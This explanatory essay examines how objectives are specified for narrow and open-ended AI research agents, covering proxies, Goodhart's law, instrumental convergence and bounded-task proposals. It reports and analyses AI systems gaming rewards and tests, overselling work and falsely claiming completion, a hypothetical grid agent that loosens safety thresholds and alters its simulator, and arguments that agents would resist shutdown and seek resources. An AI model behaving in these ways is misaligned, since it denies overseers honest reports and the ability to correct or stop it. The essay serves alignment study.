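# Specifying objectives for narrow and open-ended AI research agents

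## What makes a research agent's objective narrow or open-ended?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research over many steps. It may search the literature, write code, run an experiment and use the result to choose what to try next, while a person checks in occasionally or only at the end. Most research agents combine a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, with software that lets the model operate a computer. The user has to tell the agent what to achieve, which can be a concrete task with a score, such as making a small model train faster, or a broad aim, such as answering an open scientific question or making an AI system safe.

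Broad aims are hard to state in a form an agent can act on, and a capable agent with a badly worded aim can do a lot of work in the wrong direction. One possible response is to assign agents only concrete tasks, in large numbers and of many kinds, and leave the broad aim to humans. It is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems aim at what people want, whether this avoids the problem. The answer depends a good deal on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for several properties that do not always occur together.

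### Objective, specification and proxy

An objective is what people want from the agent. The specification is the written or coded statement of that objective, including any score or reward. Much of what people want is hard to measure directly, so a specification usually relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective as exam marks stand in for learning. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. On that account, a proxy consists of a rule for scoring and a set of cases to score, so a sound rule can still mislead if the cases differ from the ones people care about.

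Reward hacking means scoring well on a specification in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the rules permit but the designers did not want. Designers fix this by changing what they reward. In the second, the score is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the task. The remedy is to fix the bug or enforce limits that had been left unstated. Either kind can arise during training or after deployment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training and calls the later behaviour "specification gaming", though many writers treat the terms as synonyms.

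### Four kinds of limit

An objective can be narrow in its subject, in the time and resources it allows, in how completely anyone can check success, and in how much freedom it gives the agent to choose its methods. Even a very hard problem can have an objective that is narrow in some of these ways. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. An assignment to prove it has one subject and a clear test of success, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language (AI systems now write such proofs). But the assignment sets no deadline, and the proof may use any branch of mathematics.

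Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training an AI: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons has all five. A new diet can be described in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, so how checkable an objective is depends partly on how much of this work has already been done.

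An objective can be open-ended even when its subject and budget are tightly limited. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to detect when the data reaching a certain type of model has drifted from what the model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and a further allowance of computing time. No automatic test could establish that an agent had answered the question, so the papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues name several decisions that an agent cannot make by improving its score on a metric: which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when to abandon a failed approach and start over.

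Agents differ just as much in what they are allowed to do to reach their objective. The agents in that experiment could use a whole virtual computer and the open web. In MLS-Bench, one of the scored tests that Kirgis and colleagues survey, agents have to improve machine-learning methods but can edit only a narrow part of the code. Such limits matter even when the target is perfectly clear, because an agent can reach it in a way that nobody would have allowed.

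### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Checkability has the most developed vocabulary of the four kinds of limit. The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in November 2024 on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows him.

- **Crisp tasks** have clear criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Writing the code for an experiment is an example.
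- **Fuzzy tasks** lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Choosing the better of two research proposals is an example.
- **Hard-to-supervise tasks** are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced model is secretly pursuing an aim of its own.

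Hard-to-supervise tasks differ from fuzzy ones more than it may seem. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge it well, and an AI can learn from their judgements. When human judgement is systematically flawed, extra reviewers may all err in the same direction, and an AI that learns from their approval learns the error too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light must travel through. Physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory forced them to.

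*Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is known but it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates out tasks that are merely expensive to verify, and predicts that AI will take these over much sooner than the rest. Wei's diet example belongs in this group because the check is slow and costly, but how to do it is fairly clear.

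These differences affect which tasks people manage to turn into tests. When Anthropic built a benchmark of judgement about research proposals, its researchers found that people often disagreed, so they concentrated on cases where people agreed. This is a sensible way to get a usable score, but it leaves out the proposals that are hardest to judge. A task with a clear measure of success may also include parts that lack one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke another system into bad behaviour. The agent can count its successes, but it must first choose which behaviours to look for and how to build the test situation, then interpret what happened and decide how to present it.

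### One aim, written two ways

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) turned an aim very close to making a model more honest into a scored task for research agents. The agents had to improve Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on a measure taken from the MASK benchmark. MASK counts a model as lying when its answers under pressure contradict what it states under neutral conditions.

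The agents had to raise scores on three parts of MASK together. For each part, the scoring rule gives the share of the possible improvement that the new model achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the distance to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of the three shares, or the cube root of their product. If two parts each close half of the distance and the third doesn't improve, an ordinary average would give 0.33, but the geometric mean gives zero, so an agent has to improve all three parts to score above zero. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and an evaluator rejected any attempt that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow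 instructions. Gains were checked on a test that the agents never saw.

The open version of the assignment is one sentence: "Find out whether this model is honest, and fix it if it is not." Both versions require the same decisions, but they differ in which people make them, or whether the agent does.

| Matter to settle | Scored version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| What honesty is | People settled it by choosing MASK | The agent decides |
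| Which situations count | Those in the benchmark, plus the held-out test | The agent decides |
| Whether there is a fault to fix | Assumed from the original scores | The agent must find out |
| How to change the model | The agent decides, within fixed rules | The agent decides |
| What damage is acceptable | A check on three abilities; other damage goes unseen | The agent decides |
| When the work is done | After 48 hours, or when scores stop rising | The agent decides, unless someone sets a limit |

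In the scored version, the agent does not decide whether a higher score means a more honest model, and that question remains unsettled. A model could score higher by being vague, because a model that avoids committing itself has fewer beliefs to contradict. A human researcher who proposed a method for the same task warned that a model which stops expressing beliefs "would look safer while being less honest". The damage check can also miss smaller drops. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with the sample sizes they used, it would reject a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

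Honesty also covers more than answers to questions under pressure. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A model could do well on MASK and still behave like this. An agent with the open assignment might discover this, because it is not confined to MASK. But it would also have to decide how to tell a lie from a mistake, and how much evidence would justify calling the model honest.

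Automated auditing could provide some help. One AI agent places a model in invented situations, and a separate AI judge grades the model's conduct. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls this the best alignment metric available and "very imperfect". He also argues that researchers have made progress measurable in several areas of alignment, and could do so in others by writing a detailed marking scheme and refining it until it is hard to exploit. If he is right, some open assignments will become scored ones, but someone would still have to judge whether each new marking scheme captures what people meant by honesty.

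### Instruction, ability and learned goal

A system's abilities can be narrow or broad regardless of the instruction it is given. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality, with levels from 0 to 5 on each. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 1 for both generality and efficacy. It can do nothing outside the game, whatever the instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3 for both when it has tools to work with. A Waymo self-driving car gets only 2 for generality but 4 for efficacy, because it moves through real traffic. A system with a small range of skills can therefore still do serious harm.

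The agents in the honesty task ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, and were given a narrow instruction. Such a model may well be able to find and read a file of test answers, and the instruction does not remove that ability. Chen and colleagues therefore also limited what the agents could do, by keeping the held-out data under a separate user account that the agents' account had no permission to read.

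A learned goal is what a trained system actually aims at, judged by what its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. It may differ from any instruction and from the specification its developers trained it on. Suppose developers reward an agent, over thousands of practice tasks, for raising models' honesty scores. The agent might come to aim at honest models, at high scores, or at the approval of whoever reads its reports. These goals produce the same behaviour while good scores require honest models, but different behaviour once the agent finds an easier way to raise the scores. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat alignment as a problem with the goals that systems come to pursue. They are particularly concerned with misaligned goals of broad scope, which they argue could lead a system to seek power. An agent given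 a narrow instruction may still have a broad learned goal, and nobody can tell from the instruction what that goal is.

It also matters whether "many narrow tasks" describes many systems or one. Developers could build a separate system for each task, as in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services, where systems that each perform a bounded task together cover a wide range of work. Or they could train a single system on thousands of bounded tasks, and that system may be very general even though every task is narrow. Some developers hope for this result. Bowkis and colleagues describe the suggestion that training on an ever wider set of mostly checkable tasks will also produce skill at uncheckable ones.

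In the honesty task, five agents worked in parallel, each with its own attempts and memory file, and shared results through a common forum. Claude Opus 4.8 drove all five agents and was also the monitor that approved their code. A blind spot in that model could therefore affect both the agents and the monitor.

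## Why are broad goals hard to specify?

People could try to write down in advance everything that the one-sentence honesty assignment leaves to the agent, including what honesty is, which situations count and what damage is acceptable. Three things get in the way when the goal is broad. First, what people want has too many conditions for anyone to write them all down. Second, any score that stands in for the goal contains errors, and an agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find them. Third, if the goal has no limits, resources, influence and continued operation all help to achieve it, so an agent has a reason to seek them even though nobody asked it to. These difficulties rest on different assumptions, and narrowing the task does not reduce them equally.

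### Unstated conditions

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the imagined system gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the story as an example of a goal that differs from what people care about. A clause forbidding this plan would rule out only one of a great many bad plans, and people would have to think of the others before the agent did.

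*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises two mathematical results that make this more precise. The first is that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that measures only some of the features people care about can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. This can happen when features compete for the same resources. For example, if the score rewards speed and omits safety, moving any resource from safety to speed raises the score. The second result is that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to avoid reward hacking, whatever the environment and whatever people truly want.

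Sometimes nobody knows the full goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of being a good scientist, which is very hard to quantify, so institutions count citations instead.

Thorstad replies that Russell's story assumes a system that takes its instructions literally, as if someone had coded them as a formula. Language models are fairly good at interpreting what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

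This seems right about the problem of taking instructions too literally, and it makes the older examples much less convincing. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do during long tasks when nobody points out a bad plan and asks about it. A model's understanding of an instruction also doesn't correct flaws in the score used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, without getting more answers right.

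### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A small calculation can show that how badly a measure fails depends on the errors in it.

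Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.65 on average, which puts the average winning score at 2.65 × 1.41, or about 3.7. To find out how much of this is quality, one can use a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). When both averages are zero, it reduces to

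expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.9, and the other half is error that happened to favor it.

Selecting by score was still worthwhile. A method picked at random would have an expected quality of zero, and a perfect measure would have found a method with a quality of about 2.65. If the error is pure chance, retesting the winner will reveal the exaggeration, because the new score will average 1.9. Retesting won't reveal an error that is built into the measure, since a measure of honesty that scores vague answers too highly, for example, will do so again on the second test.

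A heavy-tailed error changes the result much more. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. The Cauchy distribution, another bell-shaped curve, is a simple example. An error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws from the standard normal distribution, but about once in 16 from the standard Cauchy. The table gives the expected quality of the winner when quality is standard normal and only the error distribution differs.

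| Candidates tried | Normal error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 1.87 | 0.04 |
| 15,000 | 2.79 | 0.0004 |

When errors are normally distributed, more search keeps finding better methods, although their scores increasingly overstate their quality. With Cauchy errors, the highest-scoring of three methods is much better on average than the highest-scoring of 150. The top score among 150 is typically around 70, which a method can reach only through an enormous error. Good and bad methods are almost equally likely to have such an error, so the top score is almost no evidence of the method's quality.

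Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Let V be quality and X an independent error, and accept only candidates whose score is at least t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the threshold rises, the candidates that pass it become no better on average than candidates chosen at random. If the error has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality instead rises without limit.

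A high overall correlation between score and goal does not rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that can take any value between 0 and 1 and a score whose error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Among the top scorers, goal and score can become negatively correlated, so choosing still higher scores does harm. By their rule of thumb, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and a search that keeps one method out of 150 is even more selective.

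It is less clear which kind of error real scores have. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human judgement, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But their positive result also requires the error to be independent of quality, and they think real scores violate this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same when goal and error are both light-tailed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* nevertheless reports cases in which true quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Independent normal errors cannot produce that fall, so it must have had another cause.

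*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The normal calculation covers only the regressional kind, in which the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, and milder optimisation may give no warning of this. In the causal kind, changing the proxy does not change the goal because the two were only correlated. In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the proxy for their own ends.

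El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user and gradually changes the user's tastes. They used a measure to choose among 100,000 settings of the algorithm, but it underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, yet the setting it ranked highest scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They describe this as a toy model, but it shows that an algorithm's effects on its surroundings can make a well-correlated measure fail badly.

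### Instrumental subgoals

An agent may also cause trouble through what it does on the way to its goal, even if the goal itself sounds harmless. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), uses "drives" for tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that plays chess. It plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so it will resist. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The argument has these steps:

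1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to achieve its goal best.
2. The goal depends on the future, so the system will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run and keeping the same goal.
3. More computing power, money or materials would also help.
4. The system can foresee that people might switch it off, change its goal or withhold resources, and it has some means of preventing this.
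5. Nothing else that it values, and no cost, outweighs the gain.
6. It will therefore try to stay in operation, protect its goal and acquire resources.

Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and discusses five such intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

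Limiting how much an agent has to produce does not necessarily limit the resources it uses, because the agent can keep checking that it has met its goal. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

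The main objection is that real systems need not maximise anything, contrary to step 1. Omohundro defends the step with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. He argues that a system is open to losses of this kind if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility (a numerical value for each outcome, weighted by its probability), and that a system that can improve itself will remove the weakness. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility must be open to such losses. Another objection is that any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function, so describing a system as a utility maximiser predicts nothing. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments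 imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that the pressure towards consistency still moves systems towards pursuing goals. This is a more modest claim than Omohundro's, and how strong the pressure is in practice remains an empirical question.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent errors from errors that vary between attempts. Longer chains of reasoning and action made models' errors less consistent, and more capable models were not reliably more consistent. On this evidence, an advanced system that fails at a complex task will probably fail erratically rather than steadily pursue the wrong goal. But an inconsistent agent can still do damage, and the result does not show that future training will leave models this inconsistent.

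Thorstad objects mainly to step 5. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To conclude that AI will disempower humanity, one has to show that agents will want power enough to accept that result, not just that power would be useful to them.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seems to supply the missing support. They compare an action that leaves an agent with many later options with one that leads to a single shutdown state. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. By the same method of counting,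 most agents would choose to go there. If that seems absurd, we can learn little from the count about what a trained agent will pursue, since training does not assign rewards by shuffling them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He assumes expected-utility maximisation, which he calls a substantive assumption, and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals, so the claim is less predictive than it first appears. It is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. The argument is therefore weakest for agents like those in the honesty task, which have only 48 hours and one forum.

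### A theorem about fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) combines incomplete specification and strong optimisation in one mathematical model. It examines how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes it in advance, and the agent then finds the plan that maximises it.

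Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an agent that acts at random with one that expertly pursues a random objective. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective will try to rearrange the world into some arbitrary state, which people would almost certainly hate. The researchers consider settings in which acting at random is far better than expertly pursuing a random objective, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

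Their first theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent knows how its environment works and maximises the objective perfectly.
- The true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about the rest.
- These values are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

To stay above the threshold, the objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

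bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D compares the safety threshold with the value of pursuing a random objective, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer cannot know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, and so has to provide for many.

The required length of the objective depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Marklund and colleagues' simplest version, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. They reach a prohibitive figure by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are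 long records of future requests, data and logs. One such record might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might have to provide for millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that people's preferences have little pattern. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that knowing the value of one group of outcomes doesn't help predict the value of another. Actual preferences are more regular. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to it in the next, and an AI can learn this from a few examples. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of such generalisation to future work, and this gap seems to be the weakest point in applying the theorem to systems that learn from human language.

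A third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limits on capability. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than random action, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right strength. Two common ways to limit optimisation are to keep a trained model close to the model it started from and to stop training early. Kwa and colleagues show that the first can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can then stay very close to its starting point and earn an enormous score without becoming more useful.

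Narrow objectives can also be dangerous. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The objective covers only one subject, but the agent controls a grid. In this model, a short, simple objective is more dangerous than a more detailed one when the agent is unlimited, because it contains less information about what people want. Narrowing an objective helps when it reduces what the agent can do.

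The theorem does not rule out other ways to avoid the problem. Designers can keep correcting the objective while the agent works, or let the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They can also score actions directly, for instance by training a system to imitate people. Developers also often stop training early and deploy a fixed model, which does not explicitly maximise any objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe, so the objection that real systems need not maximise anything applies here too.

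### What remains in a narrow task

The proxy problem affects narrow tasks too, because the calculation does not depend on how broad the subject is. An agent that tries 150 ways of raising an honesty score selects for flaws in the honesty test as well as for honesty. The main exceptions are tasks with a nearly faultless check, such as formal proofs. Narrow tasks also have unstated conditions, though fewer of them. The honesty task needed rules against copying a stronger model's answers, and its check for damage covered only three abilities. Narrowing a task can help most with instrumental subgoals, but only if the task limits time, resources and permitted actions as well as the quantity to produce, and if the agent has not learned a broader goal than the one in its instructions.

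## Why might bounded tasks avoid these problems?

Arguments about the danger of broad goals usually involve a single, very capable agent that pursues one large aim. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody needs to build such an agent, because people could get everything it offers from a large collection of AI services. Each service would do a limited job for a client, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

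### Research as a set of services

Drexler observes that people already divide AI development into jobs such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network structures and designing chips. These jobs depend on one another only loosely, and none requires a worker who can do everything. He expects AI to take them over gradually. Progress could then become very fast, because better tools help build the next tools, but no system would have to rewrite itself or act as an agent in the wider world.

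General ability comes from the collection as a whole. If a client needs something that no existing service provides, other services can discuss the request, propose a design, build the new service and test it. Developing a service is itself a task with a budget and a deadline. The argument as a whole runs as follows:

1. Practical work, including research and development, consists of tasks that people can limit in scope, time and resources.
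2. A system can apply any level of intelligence to a task of this kind.
3. Self-preservation, extra resources and the other instrumental subgoals help mainly with goals that reach far into the future. In a bounded task they waste effort, and developers can train the waste away.
4. Creating a new service is also a bounded task, so the collection can grow to cover whatever people want done.
5. People can choose the larger aims and decide between plans, so no system has to hold those aims itself.
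6. People can therefore use very capable AI on broad problems without specifying a broad goal for any system to pursue.

The claim about intelligence comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler points out that the thesis, usually cited as a warning that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, equally allows such a system to have a small one. Google's translation system, for example, had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. More knowledge of history or chemistry would improve its translations but would not give it a use for more computers next year.

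The claim about waste is more surprising, since strong optimisation is what makes a flawed score dangerous. Drexler compares optimisation to engineering, where a competitive race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. If an objective covers a limited space and time, and also penalises resource use and effects outside the task, optimising harder removes whatever the task does not need, including planning about unrelated matters. The argument fails without those penalties, and Drexler says as much about open-ended objectives that barely penalise resource use.

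AI development since 2019 has followed only part of this account. Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that separate services would stay competitive, because systems trained on a whole problem had tended to beat systems assembled from parts. The agents in the honesty task support his doubt, since they ran on a general model with far more ability than the job required. Developers can train such a model once and reuse it for thousands of tasks, so efficiency has not removed unneeded abilities in the way the race car comparison suggests it would. People did use the agents much more like Drexler's services, on a single job with strict time limits.

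Drexler also applies the argument to cancer research. He quotes a draft by the AI researcher Nate Soares, which warns that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers have no reason to treat cancer research as one task. It includes modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, and different systems could help with each. Laws and institutions already require human oversight of trials on people, and AI could assist that oversight with models that predict which consequences of a plan people would object to.

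Nobody in this arrangement has to define human welfare, and individual tasks don't need formal definitions either. Developers of translation systems never wrote down what it means to translate a sentence, because the examples, scores and limits on computing conveyed it well enough. But much still depends on the people who choose the tasks. Drexler accepts that they could use AI services to build the kind of agent he hopes to avoid, and that there is no sharp boundary between services and such agents. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also calls for more study of whether services could combine into something that behaves like an agent.

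### Leaving the larger aim to people

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a similar division of labour for a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with a broad range of abilities at or above human level. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sovereign may be too hard to build safely in practice.

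A task-directed system can ask its user what an unclear order means, before it starts or while it works. It needs only enough ability for the tasks at hand, so developers can limit its powers. The user also has less to explain. Describing a cure for cancer that kills no patients and causes no other harm is still difficult, but probably easier than describing everything that matters to people. Arbital estimates that using a task-directed system instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky still advises researchers to think about the sovereign first, because they are then more likely to list all the problems and can check which of them a particular task-directed design makes easier.

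This proposal deliberately leaves out a general account of what is good and any forecast of how today's tasks will affect the distant future. Both remain the user's responsibility. Arbital calls the result a moral hazard, because people with a powerful and obedient system face the temptation to misuse it every time they give an order.

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related distinction about what an AI should learn from people. An ambitious learner works out people's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow learner works out what someone is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It doesn't need a view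 on how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, or on which kinds of creature matter morally.

Christiano thinks narrow learning could go further than it first appears. People have fairly clear intermediate aims, which include understanding what they want and keeping control of the AI systems they use. An AI could learn these aims and pursue them as cleverly as it can. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and so gradually work out their long-term values. But the AI would need a reliable grasp of "meaningful control". Christiano is also not certain that anything short of the ambitious approach will be enough in the end, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans.

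*What is narrow value learning?* uses a stricter definition, in which the AI produces the behaviour people want in one domain but need not do so in new circumstances. Imitating a person is the simplest example. This approach suits routine laboratory work better than discovery, which tends to create new circumstances.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how many decisions people should have to make for an AI system. In a discussion below the Arbital article, Christiano argues that a system which needs a person for every medium-term and long-term decision will soon become impractical, because the people deciding will want advice from other AI systems, which will also need people to direct them. He would let an AI predict the instruction a person would have given, and sees little loss of safety as long as its errors are harmless. Yudkowsky answers that predicting people this well may be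 far harder than building a system that makes a burrito, avoids unnecessary side effects and reports any large ones it expects. This matters for research agents because more tasks mean more choices about what to do next, and if another AI makes those choices, people have still delegated part of the broad aim.

### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI without goals, whereas the others would limit its goals. His "Scientist AI" would explain evidence and estimate probabilities without preferring one outcome to another. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop it, compares this to a scientific theory, which describes the world without prescribing how it should be. Such a system could have extensive knowledge of a disease without having the goal of curing it.

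Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor would be trained without reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. He writes in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people could trust the system when it expressed high confidence, although it might not reveal everything it had learned. Training could still accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. LawZero concludes in its formal safety case that this is improbable, given certain assumptions about training. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. These patterns are rare at the start of training, no training signal directly encourages them, and the constraints that keep predictions accurate penalize them.

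LawZero says its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. It is researching such agents, and Bengio hopes to extend the guarantees to them with similar mathematics. Leaving out these agents matters because a predictor can estimate which of two experiments is more likely to succeed, but someone still has to decide what the research is for and carry it out. Developers who use the predictor to block another AI's dangerous actions also have to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable.

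The table shows how each proposal deals with the three difficulties of broad goals.

| Proposal | Incomplete statement | Flawed proxy | Instrumental subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | People describe separate tasks and never define human welfare | Testing, rival systems and user feedback may expose the flaw | Limits and charges make them wasteful |
| Task-directed AI | The user describes one task and answers questions about it | The user can check results, and the system need not optimise as hard | The task ends, and developers can limit the system's powers |
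| Narrow value learning | The AI learns present aims and leaves distant ones open | The AI keeps collecting examples and asking questions | The AI may seek resources, but under its user's control |
| Scientist AI | The predictor needs no goal, but its users must word their questions well | Training aims at accuracy and not at human approval | The predictor has no use for them, but an agent built on it might |

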